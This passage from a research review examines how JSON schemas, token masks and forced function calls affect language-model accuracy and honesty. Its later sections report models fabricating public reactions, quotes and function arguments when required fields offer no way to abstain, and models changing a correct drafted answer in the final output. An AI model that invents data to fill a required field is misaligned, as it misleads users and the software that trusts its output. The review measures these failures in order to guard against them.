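Nguyen and colleagues also tested ten open models with and without the constraint, keeping the prompt the same. They used Last Letter and a harder version with eight names. The models either reasoned inside a JSON field or reasoned in prose before giving a JSON answer. Across the 40 comparisons where the constraint fixed only the format, it never lowered a model's average score.

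The constraint made no difference when a model already followed the format. Qwen3-8B wrote valid JSON for every question in the eight-name task and scored 34.4% with and without the mask. Qwen3.5-9B wrote valid JSON only 60.4% of the time. The mask raised this to 99.3%, and the model's score rose from 41.3% to 60.9%.

The method nearly guarantees these results. The researchers used greedy decoding, in which the mask leaves a valid output unchanged, and they gave invalid outputs no credit. The experiment confirms that the software worked as the theory predicts, but it could hardly have shown that masking does harm.

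Strict scoring can also make the benefit of a mask look very large. On GSM8K, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% when the prompt asked it to reason inside JSON, with only 0.2% of its responses readable. It scored 86.7% when a mask enforced the format and required a whole number. But it also scored 82.9% without a mask when it could reason in prose first, so it could already solve most of the problems.

The format itself sometimes made a large difference to accuracy. SmolLM3-3B wrote valid JSON for 97.6% of the eight-name questions but got none of them right. It scored 14.4% when it could reason in prose first. Enforcing the format changed neither score, so the mask did not cause the difference.

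### Long schemas and forced function calls

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, measured large losses in accuracy without using token masking to enforce a schema. Fan gave four models 100 hard maths problems and compared three prompts. The first asked the model to think step by step, the second asked for a detailed analysis in prose, and the third asked for the same analysis in a long JSON schema. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

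| Model | Short prose prompt | Detailed prose prompt | JSON prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | Not reported | 44.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

The detailed prose prompt shows how much of the loss comes from longer instructions. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the longer instructions lowered the score by 8 points, and the JSON format lowered it by another 28. On easy maths problems, the JSON prompt changed no model's score by more than 4 points.

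Much of Haiku's loss came from a limit on response length. At 2,048 tokens, 49% of its JSON responses were cut off. Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens increased its score from 52.5% to 84.0%, leaving a gap of 4.7 points. Lee and colleagues used the higher limit and simpler schemas, which may help explain why they found no loss for the same model.

GPT-4o-mini had a different problem, since none of its responses reached the limit and raising it improved the model's score only from 34% to 36%. The size of the schema mattered more. The model scored 58.3% with a schema that had one field for reasoning, 47.1% with a medium-sized schema and 36.3% with the full one. A schema with no room for reasoning also hurt some models. GPT-4o scored 17.0% when it could give only an answer and 56.3% in free text.

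The largest loss came from forced function calling, in which the interface requires the model to reply with a call to an outside program. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 60% to 10%. The model wrote only the values for the call, with no reasoning before them. When it could choose whether to call the function, it did so on only 8 of the 100 problems and scored 57%.

Fan concludes that structured output harms a model when the task already uses most of its capacity. Across the hard tasks, less capable models tended to lose more accuracy. But free-text accuracy alone does not predict the loss, because Sonnet and Haiku had nearly the same free-text scores and lost different amounts.

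The evidence that stronger models are unaffected is also weaker than it appears in the table. When Fan retested Sonnet with the long schema, it scored 60% and 63%, compared with 93% in the original run of that experiment. Fan attributes the drop to changes in Anthropic's service, since Sonnet's other scores stayed stable, but could not inspect the system to confirm this. Claude Opus 4.7's score on competition maths problems fell from 96.2% to 91.0% when it had to answer in JSON, but that difference of seven problems out of 133 is not statistically significant.

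### Using a mask without asking for the format

In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo (2025) tested the combination that Lee and colleagues left out, a mask with no format request. They used 11 open models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. Five were base models, which are trained only to continue text, and six were instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow instructions.

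The models answered questions about a passage from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The table gives the percentage of responses that contained the correct answer.

| Model | Prose prompt, no mask | Prose prompt, JSON mask | JSON prompt, JSON mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, tuned | 75.1 | 71.5 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek, tuned | 68.2 | 53.5 | 56.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, tuned | 67.6 | 57.3 | 57.2 |
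| Mistral 7B, tuned | 81.1 | 70.9 | 73.7 |
| OLMo 7B, tuned | 59.4 | 17.4 | 50.6 |
| Phi-3, tuned | 72.8 | 70.0 | 63.2 |
| Llama 8B, base | 42.5 | 37.7 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek, base | 75.9 | 4.8 | 53.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, base | 75.4 | 12.1 | 58.1 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 64.7 | 4.6 | 71.5 |
| OLMo 7B, base | 72.0 | 14.8 | 38.0 |

With the prose prompt, adding the mask lowered every model's score, and four of the base models almost stopped working. Also asking for JSON recovered much of the loss in most cases. A format request can therefore lower accuracy without a mask and raise it with one, which makes it hard to attribute a fixed share of the lost accuracy to either the request or the mask. Lee and colleagues added the request first and the mask second, and the opposite order could have made the mask look much worse.

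Schall and de Melo conclude that constraints often help base models and often hurt tuned models. On SQuAD, all six tuned models scored lower with the JSON prompt and mask than in prose, by an average of about 8 points. But only two of the five base models improved, and the other three lost between 17 and 34 points.

The scoring method may exaggerate these losses. A response counted as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it, so a long prose response had more chances to include the answer than a short JSON field. The researchers also chose the best prompt separately for each condition, so the first and last columns differ in more than format.

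Schall and de Melo also measured factual truth more directly, by asking models to write short biographies and checking each claim. For five of the six tuned models, a larger share of the claims was correct in enforced JSON than in free text. For the tuned Llama model, the share rose from 36.4% to 46.7%, but the average number of claims per biography fell from 103 to about 45. Its JSON biographies therefore contained roughly 21 true and 24 false claims, compared with 37 true and 65 false in free text. The constraint reduced the number of false claims mostly by making the biographies shorter.

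Results were mixed on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Schall and de Melo imitated a constraint by placing the opening characters of a JSON object before each possible answer, then compared the answers' probabilities. Four of the six tuned models did worse with the JSON opening and two did better. For example, Mistral fell from 49.2% to 37.5%, while Llama rose from 51.8% to 56.1%.

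### Why the estimates still differ

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern from Lee and colleagues. It tested three models on the same task and schema. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between a gain of 5.7 points and a loss of 3.4. Enforcing a JSON grammar then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Ray's *The Constraint Tax* (2026) also studied small models. According to Fan's summary, enforcing a schema made every output valid but lowered accuracy by up to 8.7 points. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* likewise attributes the lost accuracy to enforcement, which it says disrupts the model's reasoning.

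These findings are compatible with the proof by Nguyen and colleagues. If the software did nothing except mask tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could lose 25.3 points only if at least about a quarter of its unmasked responses were correct but broke the grammar. In that case, the mask forced the model to answer those questions in a different form, and it got many of them wrong.

This kind of loss requires both the format request and the decoder's mask. Without the mask, a model can follow the request only partly and answer in a form it handles better, so the request looks harmless. The mask prevents this, so the full loss from the format appears only when the mask is applied. A model that nearly always follows the request would lose most of that accuracy before the mask was applied.

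This explanation probably accounts for only a small loss in the models that Lee and colleagues tested. The mask made an additional 36.5% of the models' outputs valid, and accuracy fell by 1.6 points. If the whole loss came from those outputs, about 4 correct answers were lost for every 100 outputs the mask made valid. Lee and colleagues report how many unmasked outputs were valid and how many were correct, but not how many were both correct and invalid. That number would give an upper limit on how much accuracy each model could lose because of the mask.

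## Reasoning freely before the constraint applies

A format request and a mask can both make a model give an answer before it has worked through the problem. Developers can avoid this by letting the model reason first and constraining only the final answer. This usually recovers most of the lost accuracy, but the formatted answer does not always match the reasoning.

### Why the order of the fields matters

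If a schema puts an "answer" field before a "reason" field, the model has only the question and a few characters of JSON to work from when it answers. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* gives an example with a schema that has only an answer field. Asked to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 for x, the masked model returned 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, instead of the correct answer, 14.

Adding a reason field after the answer would not have helped. The decoder never goes back, so the model would have written its explanation with 27 already in the text. The two orders correspond to different calculations:

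answer first: P(answer | question) × P(reason | question, answer)

reason first: P(reason | question) × P(answer | question, reason)

These products would be equal in a consistent probability distribution. But a language model computes each factor separately, and it may put little probability on the right answer until the reasoning is in its context.

The order of the JSON fields probably explains GPT-3.5 Turbo's near-zero score on Last Letter in JSON mode. This order is easy to overlook because programs that read JSON usually ignore it. In Fan's tests, adding a reasoning field to an answer-only schema raised GPT-4o's score from 17.0% to 58.7%. The extra field made much less difference to three other models. Fan did not use a mask, so those models may have written their reasoning outside the JSON.

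### What a finite list of answers rules out

Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *CRANE*, prove that a model cannot solve some problems in general if its whole output must come from a finite list. They make three assumptions about the model:

- It has a fixed number of layers.
- The precision of its internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.
- It always gives the same output for the same input.

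A model runs once through its layers to produce each token. Earlier work showed that a constant-depth threshold circuit can reproduce this calculation. Such a circuit consists of simple gates that each output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1, and its number of layers doesn't depend on the length of the input. If the list of outputs is finite, the outputs have a maximum length, so the model runs at most a fixed number of times. A constant-depth circuit can therefore reproduce the whole calculation.

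Most complexity theorists believe that such circuits cannot solve certain problems at every input size, such as deciding whether a network of one-way links contains a path from one point to another. If they are right, no model of this kind can solve that problem for networks of every size when it may output only "yes" or "no".

Letting the model write out its reasoning removes this limit. Banerjee and colleagues prove that for any computation that finishes in a polynomial number of steps, there is a model that can write one step per token and then give its answer in the required form. The grammar only has to allow reasoning before the answer.

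The theorem doesn't predict how a particular trained model will perform on small problems, or guarantee that it will reason well if given the space. It also doesn't depend on how the decoder samples, so the same limit would apply to exact conditioning and to an unmasked model that happened to answer in one word. Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to infinite sets of outputs, such as those allowed by a schema with an unlimited text field. But if the answer comes first and must be on a finite list, the same argument applies to the answer, because the model has to determine it within a fixed number of tokens.

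### Answering first and formatting afterwards

In two-pass generation, the first request contains only the question, and the model can answer in any format. The second request supplies that answer and asks the model to rewrite it in the required format, with or without a mask. Lee and colleagues tested this on their six open models and compared it with hidden thinking, in which a model writes its reasoning in a scratchpad before the visible output. With hidden thinking, the prompt asks for the format from the start, but the mask applies only to the visible output.

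Each method had 24 combinations of model and format per task. The table counts the statistically significant changes in accuracy.

| Task | Improved by two passes | Improved by thinking | Worsened by thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 19 | 22 | 0 |
| Graduate-level science | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Logic puzzles | 13 | 13 | 8 |
| All 72 | 42 | 43 | 11 |

Two passes worsened only 2 of the 72 combinations. The average gain was 6.8 points with two passes and 9.2 with thinking. Some of the gain from thinking probably came from the extra reasoning, which can also improve answers in prose. But the format also did less harm. With thinking on, the models' average scores in structured formats ranged from 3 points below to 8 points above their free-text scores.

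Thinking seems to work because the model deals with the problem before the format. Lee and colleagues found that the number of thinking tokens for a question was similar whether or not the prompt asked for a format (a correlation of 0.72). At most 3% of the sentences in the scratchpad mentioned formatting.

Thinking did not help with writing tasks. When models had to write in LaTeX, thinking did not reduce the loss of quality and sometimes increased it, while two passes reduced it for most models. For Qwen3-32B, the loss fell from 6.8 points to 0.5 with two passes, but was 8.4 with thinking alone. Length limits can also cut thinking off before it finishes, which *Inference for Reasoning Models* gives as the reason for a Qwen model's implausibly low score of 27.2%.

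A developer can also ask for both stages in a single response. Fan told models to think in plain language first, then convert their solution to JSON. The table shows the percentage of hard maths problems each model solved.

| Model | Free text | JSON throughout | Reasoning, then JSON | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0 | 54.3 | 82.0 | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6 | 37.4 | 56.7 | 87% |
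| GPT-4o | 53.0 | 42.0 | 58.3 | Over 100% |

GPT-4o did better with the two-stage prompt than with the short free-text prompt, possibly because the two-stage prompt was more detailed. Haiku's result is also hard to interpret, because much of its loss came from the limit on response length.

### Switching the constraint on partway through

A trigger lets the software combine free reasoning and an enforced format in a single response. CRANE, the method that Banerjee and colleagues propose alongside their theorem, uses a pair of markers:

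1. The model writes without a mask until it produces the opening marker `<<`.
2. The software then masks every token that would break the grammar.
3. When the model writes the closing marker `>>`, the software removes the mask and returns to the first step.

The prompt and its examples teach the model to use the markers. Banerjee and colleagues tested CRANE on maths word problems whose answer is a formula instead of a number. Across nine models, average accuracy was 28.3% when the mask allowed only the formula, 31.6% when the model reasoned without a mask, and 36.7% with CRANE. CRANE was more accurate than both alternatives for every model. Its mask also limited formulas to variables that appeared in the problem, which probably contributed to the gain over unmasked reasoning.

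CRANE guarantees the format only between the markers, and 88% to 100% of its formulas were readable, depending on the model. The opening marker may also appear while the model is still reasoning, and the mask then interrupts it. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues call this premature triggering in *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026). Their method, In-Writing, starts the mask when the model produces the token that would normally end its response. They report that this almost eliminates premature triggering and improves accuracy by up to 27% over free generation.

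In their later study, *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen and colleagues compared In-Writing with a JSON object that had a reason field before the answer. In both, the mask enforced only the format. On Last Letter, the average score across ten models was 50.2% with reasoning inside JSON and 66.2% with In-Writing. Nearly all of the difference came from four models, including SmolLM3-3B, whose score rose from 0.2% to 53.6%. The other six models' scores changed by less than 4 points. Putting the reason field first is enough for some models, but others score much higher when they reason outside JSON.

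In-Writing beat the two-pass method on GSM8K by 0.4 to 2.8 points across nine models when the mask also restricted answers to whole numbers. It added fewer than 15 tokens per response, whereas the two-pass method nearly doubled the number of tokens.

### Drafting an answer before applying the mask

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* proposes draft-conditioned constrained decoding, a form of two-pass generation in which the second pass always uses a mask. The model first writes an unconstrained draft. The software then adds the draft to the prompt, and the model generates the structured output. The mask allows the same tokens as it would without the draft, but the model's probabilities now depend on the draft.

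Across six models and four tests of maths and logic, this raised average accuracy from 32.9% with ordinary masking to 43.5%. On GSM8K, the smallest model improved from 15.2% to 39.0% and the largest from 86.4% to 95.2%. An answer counted only if it was both correct and valid.

The researchers also compared summaries of up to 256 tokens. A language model used as a judge selected the draft-based version about 80% of the time, including when the only criterion was avoiding invented facts. This is limited evidence about truthfulness because it relies on one model's judgement and the constraint was a length limit, not a schema.

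The researchers argue that masking itself biases the output when the valid mass (Z_t) is low, and that a draft helps by making valid tokens more likely. They measure the effect of masking by summing log(1 ÷ Z_t) over all steps. The average of this sum is the KL divergence from the masked distribution to the unmasked one, which they call a "projection tax".

This tax does not directly measure bias between valid answers, because it also rises when the model gives low probability to something every valid output shares, such as an opening bracket.

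Their main ablation compares the effects of the format request and the mask on MATH-500. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in this ablation and in their other MATH-500 experiments.

| Model | No format | JSON requested, any format counted | JSON requested, only valid JSON counted | JSON enforced | Draft, then JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
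| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.2 | 50.3 | 30.0 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4 | 71.2 | 40.4 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 27.0 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.0 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

Asking for JSON lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 points, while enforcing it with a token mask lowered accuracy by another 9 to 28 points. The schema had a field for steps before the answer, so the models could still reason first under the mask. The researchers conclude that the mask caused most of the loss.

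In the middle columns, enforcing JSON gave almost the same accuracy as counting only the valid JSON that models wrote without a mask. If the prompts in the two experiments were similar, this suggests that the models lost accuracy mainly on questions they could answer correctly in some other form. That could happen even if masking did not favor some valid answers over others. The researchers did not test for such a bias, which would have required comparing masking with exact conditioning.

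Their other ablations show that drafts help, but not that valid mass is the reason:

- With the same total number of tokens, drafting still beat ordinary masking on all three models tested, by 3.4 to 9.4 points.
- A 256-token draft raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score only from 28.6% to 29.2%. A 1,024-token draft raised it to 34.8%.
- Outputs with higher valid mass were more often correct, with a correlation of 0.71. But the two Llama models, whose average valid mass rose most with a draft, gained the least accuracy.
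- When the software had five drafts to choose from, majority voting beat choosing the output with the highest valid mass by 3 to 4 points.

In another test, a small reasoning model scored 63.2% without a required format and 51.2% when a mask applied only to its answer. The score rose to 62.6% when a second model took the first model's reasoning and wrote the JSON under a mask. The researchers treat this as evidence that masking does harm even after free reasoning. But both structured versions used a mask, and the better one also added a second model. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the draft and the formatting model the same, adding a mask raised Last Letter scores by 1.1 to 3.1 points, although their mask also required exactly four letters.

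### When the final answer departs from the draft

Separating reasoning from formatting creates a new risk that a model will reach the right answer in its draft and then put a different one in the final output. A program that reads only the JSON would not detect the change.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* measures how often this step preserves a correct answer.

| Model | Correct drafts that stayed correct | Wrong drafts that became correct |
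|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 72.9% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78.5% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 83.6% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.7% | 1.3% |

Between 16% and 27% of correct drafts ended as incorrect outputs, and the second pass rarely fixed a wrong draft. Some of these losses may come from scoring, because automatic matching can miss a correct mathematical answer written in different notation. Others are probably new mistakes, since the schema required the model to write out its steps again. The study does not separate these causes.

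Models also miscopy their own conclusions when no mask is applied, and a well-chosen constraint can prevent some of these errors. In one Last Letter example from Nguyen and colleagues, the model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, but then answered "oya". With a mask that required four letters, it answered "oyaa".

A constraint can also force the final answer to contradict the draft, for example when the draft correctly concludes that the evidence is insufficient but the schema accepts only a number.

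## Required fields with no way to say "I don't know"

A schema that requires an answer prevents the model from abstaining. Suppose that over many attempts at one question, a model abstains 70% of the time, answers correctly 12% of the time and wrongly 18%. If a constraint forbids abstention, only the right and wrong answers remain, and rescaling divides each share by their total of 30%.

| Outcome | Abstention allowed | Abstention forbidden |
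|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 12% | 40% |
| Wrong answer | 18% | 60% |
| Abstention | 70% | 0% |

Accuracy rises from 12% to 40%, but the share of false answers rises from 18% to 60%. Exact conditioning produces these figures, as does any method that preserves the ratio of right to wrong answers. Token masking can change that ratio, but the model still cannot abstain. The result is consistent with the proof that masking never makes a valid correct answer less likely.

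Whether this is an improvement depends on how heavily false answers are penalized. Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a false answer loses c points. The average score is 0.12 − 0.18c if the model may abstain and 0.40 − 0.60c if it may not. Forbidding abstention therefore raises the score only if c is below two-thirds. A benchmark that measures only accuracy sets c to zero, so the constraint appears to have no downside.

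The result can be worse over a set of different questions, because a model may abstain mainly on the ones it is least likely to get right. Suppose it answers 30 of 100 questions, getting 12 right and 18 wrong, and abstains on the other 70. If it is forced to answer those 70 and only 10% of those answers are correct, the totals become 19 right and 81 wrong. If the source contains no answer to any of the 70, every forced value is a fabrication.

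### The same question in three formats

Usman built the PhantomFill benchmark from questions that the input cannot answer. The main test uses 40 invented social-media posts about topics such as health, finance and parenting. Each post comes with engagement counts, for example 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. The models had to describe how people had reacted, in one of three formats:

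- Two to four sentences of prose.
- A JSON schema with an escape value in every field: "insufficient_evidence" for closed lists, and `null` for text and arrays.
- A JSON schema with required fields and no escape values. The fields included a sentiment from a closed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote.

Usman requested the schema in the prompt but did not enforce it with a mask. Each model had 40 trials per format, except Claude Opus 4.8, which had 53 in each JSON format. The table gives the percentage of outputs that contained a fabrication.

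| Model | Prose | JSON with escape values | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
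| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 gives the clearest result. It never fabricated when the JSON schema had escape values, but it fabricated in all 40 trials when the schema had none. Chance cannot explain the difference (95% confidence intervals 0–9% and 91–100%), and JSON alone did not cause the fabrication. In one output, GPT-5.5 reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen. A program that tallies opinions would record "mixed" as a finding, even though it may be the least specific value on the list.

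No other model changed as much. The nine open models fabricated in 91% of their prose answers on average, so required fields could raise that average by at most 9 points. Gemma 4 e4B had the largest increase among them, at 35 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fabricated slightly less often in JSON than in prose. The experiment therefore shows that a missing escape value can make an otherwise honest model fabricate, but the only clear evidence is from GPT-5.5, because most of the other models fabricated in every format.

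The study has other limits. A single author generated all the inputs in English from templates. The closed models ran through their companies' command-line tools, which may add their own instructions. Ordinary code scored the JSON, while another language model judged the prose. That judge agreed with a second one on 93% of outputs, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.61 out of a possible 1. These scoring issues affect comparisons between prose and JSON more than GPT-5.5's jump from 0% to 100%, since the same code scored both of its JSON formats.

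### Escape values that models don't use

Adding an escape value made little difference for most of the open models in Usman's test. Even with one available, they fabricated in 94% of trials on average, slightly more often than in prose. Only Gemma 4 26B abstained in a substantial share of trials (40%).

Unexpectedly, Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated only when the schema had escape values. When every field was required, it explained in prose why it could not fill them in honestly. The escape values made the schema possible to complete, and the model then completed it with invented reactions in 58% of trials.

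Usman also tested five of the open models with a mask that enforced each schema. They fabricated in 98% to 100% of trials with required fields and in every trial with escape values. In the 200 trials that Usman tabulates (the text gives 203), the models never used the escape value for sentiment, themes or the representative reaction, and used it 12 times for how controversial the post was. In a typical output of this kind, the model called the reaction positive, listed three themes, invented a quote and then marked the controversy level as "insufficient_evidence".

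Usman concludes that the models can produce the escape value but avoid it when using it would mean not giving an answer. A simpler explanation that also fits is that the five models probably gave abstention a low probability in any format, since they fabricated in 82% to 100% of their prose answers. A mask can keep an honest value available, but it doesn't raise that value's probability relative to the other permitted values.

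The test also provides little evidence about the decoder's own effect. Without a mask, all five models had already fabricated in every trial with required fields, so enforcement could not raise the rate. GPT-5.5 was not in the enforced test, so its jump from 0% to 100% is an effect of the schema in the prompt. Nobody has measured what a mask would add for that model.

The wording of an escape value may matter too. Suppose a field's permitted values are "frustrated", "angry" and "insufficient_evidence". Without a mask, the model gives 0.60 to "not stated", 0.10 to "unclear", 0.05 to "insufficient_evidence", 0.15 to "frustrated" and 0.10 to "angry", so it would abstain 75% of the time. The mask removes the first two values, and the probability of abstaining falls to 0.05 ÷ 0.30, or 17%. Exact conditioning gives the same figure.

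Telling the model about the escape value in the prompt should reduce this problem. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) gave three older GPT models 100 questions from TruthfulQA with no supporting context. Without instructions to abstain, no reply began with the word "ABSTAIN". With instructions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini began every reply with it, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so 62% of the time. The models wrote free text and the test counted only that exact word, so replies without it could still have been correct or expressed uncertainty in other words.

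### Closed lists and free text

Fabrication also depends on the type of field. On Usman's support tickets with untranscribed calls, GPT-5.5 invented a customer sentiment every time, but it invented complaints in 3 of 20 trials and never invented a quote, writing "no quote available" instead.

A model can write such a caveat in a free-text field, but not in a closed list or a number field. Usman therefore suggests a program that checks schemas in advance and flags every required closed list without an escape value. But a caveat in a text field helps only if someone reads it. Software that prints the field as a customer quote would put "no quote available" in quotation marks, as if the customer had said it.

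A developer can also restrict a text field so tightly that a caveat won't fit. In *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer reported that a field meant for an email address contained a garbage value that wasn't a valid address. This is a single anecdote, but a field that accepts only email addresses cannot accept "no address given".

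The three Claude models fabricated nothing on the tickets, although Sonnet 4.6 had fabricated in 90% of trials on the social-media posts. Usman suggests that safety training may lead models to treat inventing one person's words as more harmful than inventing a summary of a crowd's mood. The ticket schema also asked for a word-for-word quote, which makes the missing transcript hard to overlook. Whatever the reason, a low fabrication rate on one kind of document is weak evidence of a low rate on another. The Claude models and GPT-5.5 filled every field correctly when the ticket included a transcript, so they were not refusing all such tasks.

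### Refusing by breaking the schema

Claude Haiku 4.5's score of 0% with required fields comes entirely from responses that broke the schema. In Usman's main test, it replied in prose in all 40 trials, and Opus 4.8 did so in 39 of 53. On the tickets, Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose every time. Opus returned valid JSON but used its own format, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason.

A program that expects the original schema would treat all of these replies as errors. That is a drawback, but an error at least alerts the developer, which a plausible false record does not. The Opus reply is easier to handle because software can read the reason.

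Enforcement would prevent all of these refusals. A mask would block the first word of a prose explanation, and it would block the "status" field, which isn't in the schema. The model might still put a caveat in a text field, but it would have to choose a sentiment from the list. Enforcement could therefore do more harm to these models than the format request does, although most experiments on accuracy found the opposite. Usman did not test the Claude models with a mask, so the size of this effect is unknown.

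Commercial interfaces let some refusals through. OpenAI returns safety refusals in a separate "refusal" field, and Anthropic lets them override the schema. Neither company says these exceptions cover a harmless question whose answer is missing from the document.

### When the prompt and the schema conflict

A developer might try an instruction instead of a new schema. Usman added a system instruction that forbade inferring sentiment and told the model to say so when it had no reaction data. In an earlier version of the prose task, the instruction reduced fabrication from 39% to 4%.

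With required fields, the instruction had no effect on four of the six models tested: GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B and both Gemma 4 models. GPT-5.5 fabricated in every trial with or without it. Opus 4.8 resisted fabricating with or without the instruction. Phi-4 went from fabricating in every trial to never fabricating because it wrote `null` in every field, but the schema did not permit `null`, so a mask would have blocked that solution too.

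Each model had only ten trials with the instruction, so even ten fabrications out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as about 72%. The prose result also comes from a different version of the task, so the two figures don't measure exactly how much of the instruction's benefit the schema removed. But they do show that a developer should not assume an instruction tested in prose will still work after a switch to JSON.

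### Small models that abstain in enforced JSON

Other evidence shows that small models can use an escape value reliably. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested three open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered questions using five retrieved passages, and a mask forced their output to follow a JSON schema with four fields: a decision to "answer" or "abstain", the answer, a confidence score and the reasoning.

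Setiawan varied the passages, which either supported the right answer, did not contain it, or included one edited to support a wrong answer. The table gives the share of questions the models answered, averaged over three models and two sets of questions.

| Instruction or check | Supporting passages | Answer missing | Misleading passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 91.7% | 6.2% | 58.2% |
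| Abstain if information is insufficient | 79.3% | 0.3% | 41.6% |
| Reason about sufficiency, then decide | 78.5% | 0.0% | 37.8% |
| Compare with an answer given without passages | 33.4% | 0.1% | 13.3% |

In Setiawan's test, the models almost always abstained when the answer was missing. With no instruction about abstaining, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B answered at most 3.6% of these questions. Both were also among the five models in Usman's enforced test, where they fabricated in every trial despite the escape values.

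The two experiments differ in several ways that might explain this. Setiawan's schema starts with an explicit choice between answering and abstaining, while Usman's spreads its escape values over separate fields. Setiawan also told the models to use only the supplied passages. Models may also be more likely to guess public opinion from engagement counts than to guess an answer from an irrelevant passage. Neither study separates these possible causes, but together they show that small models and masking do not always produce the failure seen in PhantomFill.

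Escape values offer limited protection against misleading passages. About 60% of the answers the models gave from these passages repeated the planted error. Those answers were false but faithful to the source. An "insufficient evidence" option didn't fit these cases, because the passage appeared to contain an answer.

Abstention also loses some correct answers. The instruction to abstain lowered the share of questions answered from supporting passages by 12.4 points, and 46% of the lost answers had been right. The comparison with an answer given without passages caught more planted errors, but it made the models abstain on two-thirds of the questions they had good evidence for. Setiawan did not test the same questions in prose, so the study doesn't show whether JSON itself made abstention more or less likely.

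Larger models also have trouble judging their evidence. In *EviBench*, Shan, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 3,182 questions about products in shopping livestreams, with images, speech and text that were sometimes missing or contradictory. The requested JSON had a field for abstention and allowed an empty value. The models also had to classify the evidence as complete, incomplete but sufficient, insufficient or conflicting. The model that most often chose the right response did so 86.83% of the time, but it classified the evidence correctly only 38.50% of the time.

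The second figure overstates the danger of fabrication, because in more than half of the questions the evidence was incomplete but sufficient. A model that called this evidence complete was wrong about its state but could still answer properly. The researchers also trained four models on pairs of inputs with the same question but different evidence, so that the right response might be to answer one and abstain on the other. Compared with ordinary training on example responses, this reduced unsupported values and citations of missing sources without making the models refuse more often overall.

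### Invented arguments in function calls

Function calls raise the same problem, because a schema can require the model to supply certain arguments. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives the example of a weather function that requires a location. If a user only asks "What's the weather?", the model may fill in "New York, NY". Anthropic writes that Claude Opus is much more likely to ask for the location, while Claude Sonnet may ask or infer one.

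A forced function call prevents the model from first replying in text to ask the user for missing information. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the software begins the model's reply so that the call comes first. The model can't write an explanation or use its thinking stage before the call, even if prompted to, so it must supply a location before it can mention that the user never gave one.

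Anthropic writes that, based on its testing, forcing a function call should not reduce performance, but it does not say whether the tests included requests with missing information. In Fan's experiment, forced calls sharply lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on maths problems. Forced calls now return an error on Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. For these models, the company recommends letting the model decide whether to call a function and enforcing the schema only on the arguments.

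Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* recommends enforcing the schema when a model invents an argument that the schema doesn't contain or chooses a value outside a closed list. Enforcement wouldn't catch "New York, NY", because the schema allows both the argument and the value.

Models can also call a function when none of the available ones suits the request. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) reports that many agents (models that act by calling functions) do this even in simple cases. *When2Call* (2025) points out that the two earlier benchmarks that included requests with missing information or no suitable function recorded only whether the model made a call. A model that made no call but invented a weather report in prose would therefore pass.

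### What providers tell developers

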